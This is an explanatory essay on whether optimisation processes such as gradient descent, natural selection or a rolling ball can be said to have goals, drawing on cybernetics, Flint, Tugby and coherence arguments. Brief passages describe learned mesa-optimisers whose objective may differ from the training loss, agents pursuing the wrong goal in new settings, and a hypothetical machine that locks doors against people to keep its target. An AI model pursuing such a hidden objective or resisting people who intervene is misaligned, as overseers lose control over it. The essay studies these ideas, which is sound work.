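# Whether optimisation processes can be described as having goals

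## What is an optimisation process, and what is a goal?

An optimisation process is any process, computed or physical, that tends to raise or lower some measurable quantity over time. One example is a program's search for the shortest delivery route. Another is the training of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, in which a procedure called gradient descent lowers a measure of error. Biologists often count natural selection as an optimisation process because it spreads whatever reproduces well, and some authors include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

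People who study optimisation processes often describe them as having aims. They say that evolution "wants" more copies of a gene, or that a training algorithm is "trying" to reduce the error. Hardly anyone says that a ball rolling into a valley wants to reach the bottom, although mathematically it does much the same thing as the training algorithm. Philosophers of biology have long asked whether such descriptions are ever literally true, and AI researchers have since taken up the question. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "goal" for at least four different things, which take a little mathematics to distinguish.

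### Going downhill

An objective function assigns a number to every possible state or solution, and optimising means making that number as large or as small as possible. Most algorithms minimise by convention. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that anyone who wants a maximum can flip the objective's sign.

A local minimum is a point lower than all the points near it, and the global minimum is the lowest point of all. ("Optimum" covers both minima and maxima.) The textbook's example is the function x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. The curve has a shallow dip near x = −0.27, where its value is about −0.18, and a much deeper one near x = 1.09, where its value is about −1.05. Both are local minima, but only the deeper one is global. Someone standing in the shallow dip who could see only the ground nearby could not know that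 the deeper one existed.

Gradient descent works with only that much information. It repeatedly moves a point a small step in the direction in which the objective function falls fastest:

x_new = x − step size × slope

Where the slope is positive, the function rises to the right, so the rule moves x to the left. Where the slope is negative, it moves x to the right. The steeper the slope, the bigger the move. With many variables, the rule uses a list of slopes, one per variable, called the gradient.

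The AI researcher Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, uses the rule to calculate the square root of two. The objective function is f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2). Here are three steps from a starting guess of 1, with a step size of 0.1 (Flint's is 0.001, which gets to the same place more slowly):

| x | f(x) | slope at x | next x |
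|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.0016 | −0.224 | 1.422 |
| 1.422 | 0.0005 | 0.132 | 1.409 |

The true value is slightly more than 1.41421. The second step overshoots it and the third comes back too far. Each later step lands on the opposite side of the true value from the one before and cuts the remaining error by roughly 40%.

An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards and stays in. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Both √2 and −√2 are attractors for this program, and a starting guess of −1 leads to −√2.

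The basin doesn't include every starting point, so Flint's claim that the initial estimate can be any number whatsoever is too strong. At 0, the local maximum between the two minima, the slope is zero, so x never moves. Flint's code stops once the slope is close enough to zero, so it would halt immediately and return 0 as the square root of two. With the step size of 0.1, a guess of 3 jumps to −5.4, then to about 53, then to about −60,000, and never converges. With Flint's smaller step size, a guess of 3 works, so the basin depends on the procedure as well as the function.

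For the ball in the valley, height corresponds to the objective function, the low point is the attractor, and the slopes leading down to it are the basin. Friction corresponds to a sensible step size, because without it the ball would roll back and forth for ever.

### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and another adjustable number called the bias, then applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified network that sorts pictures of animals. A "paw" neuron with the value 0.17 connects to the "dog" output with a weight of 18 and to the "human" output with a weight of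 0.2, so it adds 3.06 to the score for dog and only 0.034 to the score for human. Real networks, according to the notes, don't come with neurons labelled "paw". Their neurons learn to detect patterns during training.

Training means adjusting the weights (from here on, "weights" includes the biases) to lower an objective function called the loss, which measures error on the training data. Somebody has to choose the loss, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) call it "user-specified" in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Their example is the squared distance between the network's output and the correct answer, averaged over all the training examples. With the data fixed, every setting of the weights has a loss, so the weights take the place of x above, though there may be billions of them.

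Calculating the slope over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the noise in this estimate as a benefit, because it can move the weights out of a poor local minimum. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that, without this noise, a small enough step always lowers the training loss, and adds that repeated steps typically end in at least a local minimum.

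### Four things "goal" can mean

Someone who asks for the goal of the square-root program can get four answers, all of them reasonable.

One is the function that the designer wrote down, (x² − 2)², called here the assigned objective. Textbooks usually mean this by the goal of an optimisation algorithm, and it isn't always what the designer wanted. Dive into Deep Learning says that the goal of optimisation is to reduce error on the training data, whereas the goal of deep learning is to reduce error on data in general. It illustrates the difference by adding a small ripple to x·cos(πx) to represent chance variation in a finite dataset. The ripple moves the lowest point from about 1.09 to about 1.02, so an algorithm that found the exact minimum of the rippled curve would still slightly miss the minimum of the original.

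Another answer is √2 itself, the end state that the process tends to reach. A process can have a goal in this sense without anyone having written anything down. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the biologist Ernst Mayr used "goal" in roughly this way. For Mayr, the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach an area with more oxygen, and the goal of a salmon's homing is the stream where it hatched, though he also required that an evolved program guide the process. Flint defines optimisation in terms of the tendency to reach such end states despite disturbance.

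The end state usually meets the assigned objective, but not when the starting guess is 0. The program then stays at 0, where the objective function is at its highest between the two minima. In *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, Edouard Harris makes the general point that gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, including at maxima and saddle points (flat places that are neither a minimum nor a maximum). Harris also argues that flatness is the "true objective" of gradient descent, and gives a formula for it, which he later conceded was wrong. The observation about where gradient descent stops doesn't depend on the formula.

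A goal can also be a represented aim, something inside the system that stands for the end and steers the system towards it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that control rational behaviour and combine with whatever else the agent knows. They cite rat experiments that illustrate this combination. Experimenters let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take that as evidence that it had the water as a goal. If it keeps running there, they attribute this to habit. Okasha describes a simpler mechanism that would also count, in which the system compares an inner representation of the goal with its actual state, then changes the actual state to match. Neither account requires consciousness.

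Last, a goal can be an aim that an observer ascribes to a system to predict or explain what it does. Evolutionary biologists often ascribe goals this way. In Okasha's example, they say that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. A biologist can find this explanation useful without believing that the rats have such thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds that goals help to explain and predict an agent's behaviour, but grants that no established method exists for attributing them reliably.

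Gradient descent has an assigned objective, because somebody chose the loss. It often has an end state too, provided that it starts in a basin and the step size is suitable. Nobody seriously disputes either point. The dispute is over whether reliably reaching an end state is enough to make a process goal-directed, meaning that an end it serves correctly explains its behaviour. If so, a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed too. Otherwise, the process must represent an aim or have one ascribed to it, and it is much harder to say whether gradient descent qualifies.

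People could disagree about whether Flint's program represents its objective. One line calculates the value of (x² − 2)² on every pass, but no other line uses the result. Deleting that line would not change the program's steps, which depend only on the slope, so the process minimises the function without needing its value. Someone who thinks the objective is represented could reply that the formula for the slope contains nearly all the information in the function. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) would accept at least the conclusion. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possibilities using an objective explicitly represented inside them, and they count learning algorithms as examples. A sceptic could answer that nothing in the program stands for √2, and that the program never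 compares its current value of x with a target. Both sides describe the code accurately, but they disagree about what a program must contain to count as representing an objective.

Ascribing goals to a system because they help predict its behaviour raises a different difficulty. Anyone who knows that the program "is after" √2 can predict its output without working through the steps, but so can anyone who knows that √2 is the attractor, which says nothing about aims. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is an objective fact about goals to find, whether by measuring behaviour or by probing a system's internal states. They argue that behavioural measures depend on what the investigator has already assumed about goals and agents, and that probes depend on what the internal states mean.

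### Whose goal is it?

It can also be unclear whether the goal is supposed to belong to the process, the thing it changes, or the person who set it up. In the square-root program, these are the descent procedure, the number x, and Flint. Confusing the three does no harm there, because nobody would think a number has goals. In neural network training, they are gradient descent, the network, and the engineers. The confusion matters more in this case because the network may itself be able to plan.

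Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to distinguish systems that optimise from systems that have only been optimised. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Its purpose comes from its designer, and it has no goal of its own. On their account, a network that sorts images is generally like the cap, but a network that learned in training to search among possible plans would have its own objective, which might differ from the loss.

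Biologists have long made a similar distinction between a process and its products. On the traditional view, as Okasha describes it, Darwinism rules out the idea that evolution is directed at a goal but allows that the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways. No one set up natural selection, so there is also no designer's goal to consider.

Writers use the term "mesa-optimiser" for different things. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the "base optimizer" and reserve "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that runs a search of its own. Harris calls the human designer the base optimiser, gradient descent the mesa-optimiser, and the network merely "the output artifact". A claim about a mesa-optimiser's goals is therefore about the network in one text and about the training algorithm in the other. Some systems can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is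 optimised. Flint gives the example of a tree, which grows towards a fairly predictable shape.

The answer matters for prediction because two goals can fit everything a system did in training and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in those mazes doesn't show which. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal coherently in new surroundings, in which case predictions based only on the assigned objective will be wrong.

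## Is reaching the same end despite disturbance enough for a goal?

"Goal" is easiest to define without mentioning minds when it means an end state, so engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to explain goal-directedness in terms of end states. They share the idea that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and despite interference.

### Torpedoes and feedback

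During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from a goal to correct its course. The essay that followed helped to found cybernetics, the study of complex systems, including machines and animals.

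In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as it does for a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, by which they meant a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to something else. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final condition.

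Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that it was vague to call behaviour purposeful whenever it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, so they used feedback to draw a more precise distinction. They called behaviour "teleological", an old term for explanation by purposes, only if the remaining distance from the goal controls it as it goes along. On their account, a snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before the snake could use its sight to correct it.

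Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side and overshoot further. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

Flint's square-root program fails in the same way when the steps are too big, because it also uses an error to correct itself. The slope that the program uses, 4x(x² − 2), contains the factor x² − 2, which is the amount by which the square of the current guess misses 2. On the 1943 account, the program therefore looks more like the torpedo than the clock. The classification excludes a ball rolling downhill at the first step, because the ball supplies no energy of its own and its behaviour is therefore passive.

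### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of science, among them Ernest Nagel, Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite, worked the idea into a general theory of goals in animals and machines. Nagel called it the system-property theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces its many versions to two conditions:

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
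- **Persistence:** when disturbances within a certain range occur, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance here means something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it. A falcon hunting over a field meets both conditions, since it can start from anywhere in the field and it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. The human body also meets them when it keeps its temperature at 37°C.

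Neither condition mentions purposes, so if the theory works, it explains goals entirely in terms of causes. It also makes having a goal depend on how the system is now, not on its history. As Tugby explains, a system that came together by accident could have a goal, and a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer never intended that. Applied to gradient descent, the theory implies that whether the process has a goal would depend only on where it goes and how persistently, not on an engineer's choice of loss.

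Whether the ball in the valley passes depends on what counts as a "compensating change". If someone pushes the ball up the side, it rolls back, but only because gravity pulls on it as it did before. The falcon, by contrast, changes how it flies. But if the ball is excluded because it follows an unchanging rule, gradient descent must be excluded too, since the square-root program applies the same rule at every step, whatever has happened to x. A detailed enough physical description of the falcon would also include unchanging laws.

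### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that still tends towards the same target set if something disturbs it on the way. This definition does not require compensating changes.

The system has to include both whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on. One of Flint's examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the crew will build a house. Taking down a few walls overnight only delays the house, but scrambling the chamber's contents until no builders are left alive stops it from being built. Every basin has an edge beyond which the system can't recover, and Flint says that a system pushed past it "dies".

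He compares optimising systems on three measures. Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, without changing where it is heading. Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that optimises from the part that it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Here is how four of his cases compare:

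| System | Target set | Disturbances it survives | Separate optimising part | Change needed for a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | √2 and −√2 | many changes to x | the code | one constant in the code |
| Ball in a valley | the bottom | shoves, changes of speed | none obvious | a new shape for the valley |
| Ball in a valley, with a robot programmed to get it to the bottom | the bottom | barriers as well | the robot | one sign in the robot's code |
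| Tree | a full-grown tree | loss of leaves, branches or the whole trunk | none | new genes in all its cells at once |

Adding the robot lets the system get the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, but makes the system more fragile in other ways. A single wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable the robot, whereas almost no microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. Flint places the ball and the robot on a continuous scale from weak to strong optimisation.

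He claims too much for the square-root program, though. He writes that someone could overwrite x with any value while the program is running and it would still arrive at √2. But the program goes to −√2 from −1, and also from 20, where the slope is so steep that the next step lands at about −11.8. Further out it doesn't converge at all. With Flint's step size of 0.001, each step multiplies x by

1 − 0.004(x² − 2)

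and once x² is more than 502, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows. That happens beyond about ±22.4. From 25, for example, x jumps to about −37, then 170, then −19,500, and before long the numbers are too large for Python and the program crashes. Flint had contrasted his program with ordinary code, which tends to crash when someone overwrites a variable in the middle of a run.

The definition still holds. Any value between 0 and about 15.9 leads back to √2, and the program counts as an optimising system if the target set includes both roots and the basin includes only values that lead to one of them. Flint allows target sets with several members, such as the low points of a bumpy valley.

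His example of a system that fails is a set of billiard balls bouncing around a table. They eventually come to rest, but nudging one of them on the way changes where they all end up. But whether the system fails depends on how one describes the target. If the target set is every arrangement in which the balls are at rest, then the table reaches it from any start and despite any nudge.

Flint first says that a satellite also fails, because a knock puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Near the end of the essay, however, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and he counts such loops as target sets. His earlier verdict is correct. Paths that start near a limit cycle wind in towards it, whereas a satellite knocked slightly off course follows a neighbouring orbit. This reason for failing would not apply to a satellite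 with thrusters that restored its old orbit.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint contrasts his definition with one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how unlikely its result was. Take p to be the probability that a random selection from all the possible outcomes would be at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the outcome that the agent brought about. The optimisation power, in bits, is then

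log₂(1/p)

An agent exerts one bit of optimisation if half of all outcomes are at least as good as the one it reaches, and ten bits if only one in 1,024 is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of this measure and others, adds a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Without a default, it isn't clear what baseline to use when calling the result unlikely.

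The AI researcher Daniel Filan criticised definitions of this kind with two examples, one of which was a bottle cap, later borrowed by Hubinger and colleagues. Water in an uncapped bottle could end up almost anywhere, but a cap keeps it in a very small region where it would otherwise be extremely unlikely to stay. By these definitions, the cap seems to be optimising for water in the bottle, which hardly anyone would accept.

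Filan's other example is the human liver. What the liver does leads to a much higher bank balance than most things it might do instead, because a person whose liver failed would soon stop earning money. But it's absurd to say that the liver is optimising its owner's income. Someone could defend the measure against the bottle cap example by pointing out that a bottle cap is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimiser, but that defence doesn't work for the liver, which is far from simple.

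Flint's answer to the bottle cap example is convincing. The water ends up in the bottle only if it starts there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. Also, a molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't go back in.

Flint says that the liver is a necessary part of an optimising system made up of the person and the surrounding economy, and that the question of which part is "the optimiser" need not have an answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is less convincing, because his own measure of duality assumes that the question sometimes has an answer. When a robot moves a ball, the robot is the optimising part, and nobody would say that its battery is, although the robot couldn't move without it. Flint's definition doesn't explain this difference. Deciding whether a goal belongs to gradient descent or to the network it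 trains requires such an explanation. Filan concluded that agency is a fact about a system's mechanism.

### Counting the states

The answer to the bottle cap example compares the sizes of two sets of states, so it depends on how one counts the states. Consider a hot metal bar in a cool room. Whatever pattern of hot and cold spots it starts with, it ends up at one even temperature, and if someone warms a patch of it with a match, the patch cools again. The bar seems to be an optimising system, and a fairly robust one, since cutting off a piece makes no difference, but it doesn't seem to have a goal.

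Flint has an argument that might exclude the bar and the room. He says the universe as a whole drifts towards maximum disorder but isn't an optimising system, or is at best an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of its particles are disordered, so the target set takes up almost the whole space. The same applies to the bar and the room, since nearly all the ways to share out their energy among their atoms give an even temperature.

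But this argument excludes too much. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, its energy of motion turns into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that energy among atoms than to keep it in a moving ball. So if we count every arrangement of atoms, the ball at rest in a very slightly warmer valley is also the overwhelmingly common state. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in a closed system doesn't fall, so on this count no closed system moves from a large set of states to a small one, and nothing meets Flint's definition.

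Flint suggests letting systems draw on an outside source of power because everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays. This would also help here, since a tree that takes in sunlight and gives off heat can become more ordered while making its surroundings less ordered. But the same is true of the bar, which passes heat to the room as it cools, reducing the number of arrangements open to its atoms.

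One could instead count coarser features, such as position and temperature, but then somebody has to choose the features. Suppose a programmer adds ten on/off switches to the square-root program, and the program turns them all off on every pass. The program now has 1,024 times as many starting states but the same number of target states. It is also more robust by Flint's measure, because there are ten more things one can disturb harmlessly, but it is no more like something with a goal.

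One could leave the switches out by using the simplest description that captures what the system does. This is sensible, but two observers may disagree about which description is simplest, and their results may not be close. Describing the physical computer and not just the mathematics, as Flint insists on doing, does not help either, because the switches would be real memory cells.

### Optimisers and guards that don't fit

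So far the definition has been too broad, but it also excludes some things that look like optimisation or the pursuit of a goal.

A program can minimise (x² − 2)² by algebra. It sets the slope 4x(x² − 2) equal to zero, gets 0, √2 and −√2, and picks a root where the function is lowest. It doesn't start with a guess and improve it, so there is nothing to disturb along the way. A defender of the definition can treat the whole computer as the system and say that the output cell may hold any number at the start and holds √2 at the end. By that standard, however, a program that only prints 7 is also an optimising system. Most practical solvers do work by repeated approximation, and a computer often has to approximate even the square root in an algebraic formula, but whether something is an optimiser shouldn't depend on how its hardware calculates roots.

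It seems better to concede the case. The algebraic solver meets its assigned objective, but it has no tendency to restore its answer if someone changes it. However, a robot that calculates the best route algebraically, and recalculates whenever something blocks its way, will reach its destination despite interference. The robot in its surroundings is an optimising system even though the solver alone isn't.

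Flint's definition handles most systems that only maintain a state, because they recover from disturbances, as the body does after a chill. But an advanced machine might aim only to keep a set of chess pieces in a certain position, and stop trying as soon as anyone moves one. Even if it locks the doors, watches for intruders and plans years ahead, the pieces end up in the right position only if they start there. The target set is therefore the same as the basin, which puts the machine in the same class as the bottle cap under Flint's definition.

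Including the rest of the room in the description answers the objection. A state in which a hand is reaching for the board then leads to one in which the machine has stopped the hand, and many such dangerous states lead to a smaller number of safe ones. But the difference between the machine and a bottle cap then depends mostly on robustness, since the machine resists burglars while the cap resists only a few shoves.

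### Drawing a line above the ball

One response to the ball and the metal bar is to count them as optimisers. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki about the theory of agents, accepts that systems with attractors are optimisers, and adds that the more interesting optimisers are agents. Flint similarly counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a particular place as both. So even Flint doesn't think reaching the same end despite disturbance is enough to make something a goal-directed agent.

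But he doesn't explain what the robot has that the tree lacks. A critical review published with *The ground of optimization* suggests that the difference is learning. An agent can bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer worries that researchers who studied the dangers of optimisation in general would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies from AI. A ball clearly fails the reviewer's test, and so does the square-root program, which solves one problem. Gradient descent as a general method is harder to classify, because it works on a huge range of functions but only when somebody supplies the slope each time.

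*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems theorist Francis Heylighen defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction, and derives persistence and plasticity from this. He restricts the definition to systems far from equilibrium, which need a constant flow of energy to stay as they are. This includes living things but excludes a ball at the bottom of a bowl, because Heylighen says people wouldn't intuitively see the ball's return there as goal-directedness.

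This excludes both the ball and the metal bar, and it resembles the 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour. But it doesn't obviously exclude a candle flame, which burns fuel constantly and regains its shape after a draught. It's also awkward for gradient descent, because a computer uses electricity but someone could carry out the same steps with pencil and paper, and it would be odd if whether the process had a goal depended on where the energy came from.

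Cool and colleagues object to the restriction for a related reason. They study Lenia, a simulation on a grid where each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. Every cell follows the same rule, which changes its number according to the numbers around it. Some starting arrangements produce patterns that keep their shape and glide across the grid. The researchers blanked out parts of the grid, so that nearby cells received no information from them, and ran four kinds of pattern in ten such layouts, starting each in 360 different directions. Running into a blank region could destroy a pattern. Although the rule includes nothing specifically for avoidance, three of the four kinds tended to turn away, while the fourth usually broke up.

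To find out why, they placed a small blank square at every point of each pattern in turn. A pattern's shape is an attractor, so a damaged pattern often returns to it. Its heading isn't fixed in the same way, so the pattern may recover facing another direction. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the shape became badly distorted. In the patterns that steered well, the areas where damage caused a turn generally lay in front of the areas where damage was fatal, so the pattern had time to turn before damage reached a fatal area.

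Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction excludes these patterns, though they meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. Cool and colleagues would prefer a single scale, based on the geometry of attractors and basins, that runs from the ball in the bowl to human beings. They leave open whether geometry is enough to build one.

Their experiments show that an attractor can produce surprisingly lifelike steering, but leave open whether the patterns steer in order to survive. The researchers say that the patterns could have turned towards the blank regions instead, and that the direction simply follows from how each pattern works. A critic who thinks the ball has no goal can accept these results and say that the patterns in Lenia have no goal either.

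### The cat at the mousehole

Failure raises a separate problem for theories that infer goals from successful behaviour. A cat may crouch at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes out, and the overshooting machine of 1943 never hits its light. Both seem to be directed at something, but neither reaches it, so there is no success from which to infer a goal. The crouching also doesn't show whether the cat is after a mouse or something else. Tugby thinks supporters of the system-property theory can best respond by defining goals in terms of what would happen. On this definition, the cat's goal is a mouse if the cat would persistently pursue and catch a mouse if one appeared.

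Tugby then argues that this remedy leads into an old difficulty about dispositions, which are properties such as being fragile or soluble. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire with a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, even though no current would ever flow, so being live can't simply mean that current would flow on contact. Tugby constructs the same problem for the cat. Suppose its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget about the mouse. It would never catch a mouse, but it is still crouching there to catch one.

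David Lewis tried to save the definition of dispositions by adding that the thing's relevant inner properties must stay the same for long enough. A corresponding clause for the cat would require its state of mind to stay the same, which deals with the salmon. Other counterexamples get round this clause:

- Boron rods can stop a pile of uranium from undergoing a chain reaction without changing the uranium, which still has the disposition to react. In the same way, misleading shadows might make a bird of prey miss every time, though its goal is still to kill.
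- A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck, because the noise would enrage a neighbour who would tear it apart. Likewise, the cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but cream isn't the reason why it's crouching at the hole.

Nobody could list every obstacle that the condition "provided that nothing gets in the way" would have to exclude. If an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, a definition with that condition added means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition can work, but he thinks the record so far is discouraging.

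Flint's definition is open to the same worry, since a "tendency" is itself a disposition. The worry is less serious for a computed process, because the update rule fixes what would happen from every value of x, and Flint draws the system's boundary so that nothing outside can interfere unnoticed. The problem raised by the cream example, that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal, is harder to remove. If someone changed the constant in the program's slope from 2 to 3, the program would head for √3. Its goal could therefore be √2 or the minimum of whatever function it contains, just as the cat could be after a mouse or whatever food turns up. Its behaviour with the constant unchanged fits both.

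Tugby suggests no longer trying to reduce goal-directedness to something else. Since the 1990s many philosophers have treated dispositions as real and basic features of things that explain what would happen rather than consisting in it. Goal-directedness might be a basic feature too, perhaps a special kind of disposition. An unsuccessful cat could then have a goal. This wouldn't settle the case of the ball, because philosophers who hold this view think every disposition is in some sense directed at its outcome, as a glass's fragility is directed at breaking. They would still have to say which dispositions amount to goals.

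## If every process can be said to maximise something, what does saying so add?

The cat's crouching at the mousehole fits more than one goal. This ambiguity gets much worse if any function can count as a goal, because every possible behaviour then maximises some function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that maximising a function doesn't show that a system has a goal.

### One point for doing whatever it does

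Shah was responding to what AI researchers call coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. After three swaps, they have the fruit they started with and are three pence poorer. According to these arguments, agents that avoid all such losses behave as if they were maximising a utility function, which ranks outcomes or whole histories by how much an agent prefers them. Some people inferred that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals.

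An online reply to Shah, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, sets out his objection in three steps:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed.

Every process can be said to maximise something because one can always construct a function that it maximises. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. Its utility function returns 1 if the creature does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise, where a "situation" is the entire history of the world so far. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses a simpler function, which rates the history that actually happened above every other.

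A function that awards a point for each step of the actual behaviour may not make that behaviour optimal. Suppose the creature will die of exhaustion after ten twitches without a break. Resting for one step would lose it a point, but it might then live to twitch a hundred more times. To fix this, the function can award nothing after the first departure from the actual behaviour, or give 1 to the actual history and 0 to all others.

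The second premise rests on intuition, since Shah doesn't define goal-directed behaviour formally. One of his examples is a robot whose motors follow a random number generator. If the robot can be said to have the goal of moving exactly as it does, then everything is goal-directed and the term is useless. The reply to Shah calls his argument "technically sound" but says he misses a connection between coherence and goals. I think that is fair to the argument, which concludes only that the mathematics of coherence can't establish by itself that capable AI systems have goals, though they may well have them.

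### Inventing a world to match the behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that requiring a goal to belong to a rational agent, with beliefs that it revises sensibly, does not exclude any goals either, even silly ones. They treat a system as a black box that receives a sensor reading and produces an action at each step, and describe it only by its policy, a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation.

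An observer then invents an environment for the box and a success signal, which may come at any step and which the box may not be able to see. McGregor and colleagues call this combination a teleo-environment. The environment represents the beliefs attributed to the box, which may be wrong, and the signal represents its goal. If no other policy has a better chance than the box's of producing success at least once, the observer can consistently treat the box as a rational agent with those beliefs and that goal.

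Every system passes this test for some teleo-environment. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all policies are equally good and therefore optimal. A stricter test requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one, so that anyone who knows the beliefs and the goal can work out the behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that the policies that pass this stricter test are exactly the deterministic ones, which leave nothing to chance.

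A simple example shows why deterministic policies pass. A box has a button and a light that turns red or green at random in each round. The box presses the button on green and waits on red. In the invented environment, each correct response has a 10% chance of bringing success, but a single wrong response makes success impossible from then on. The box never makes a mistake, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A box that always pressed the button would succeed one time in eleven. Any other policy that departs from the rule might do so before its first success, so it also does worse. The same construction works for any other fixed rule, such as waiting on green and pressing on red.

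A random policy fails the stricter test because its chance of success is an average of the chances of the actions it picks between. If pressing would succeed 60% of the time and waiting 40%, a box that tosses a coin to decide succeeds 50% of the time, while one that always presses succeeds 60% of the time. If pressing and waiting are equally likely to succeed, then always pressing, always waiting and tossing a coin do equally well.

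A goal can single out a random policy if the system has limited memory and the policy is compared only with others the system could follow. Suppose a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he turns too early, and if he never turns, he misses the road. Turning with probability one half at each junction works a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

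Requiring beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't help much. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one teleo-environment remains optimal, after each step, for an updated version of it. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, but also assumes that the agent hasn't yet succeeded. The agent can ignore cases where it has already succeeded because it needs only one success and has nothing more to gain in them.

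McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. They admit that their framework provides no way to judge which descriptions are better than others, and they doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail.

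### Choosing how to measure distance

Whether a process goes downhill also depends on choices the observer makes, even though going downhill sounds like a more demanding condition than maximising something. For example, a leaf might spiral into a drain, always moving sideways as fast as it moves inwards. Its distance from the drain is a strict Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls along a system's path until the system comes to rest. But the leaf doesn't seem to follow the steepest descent, which would take it straight in.

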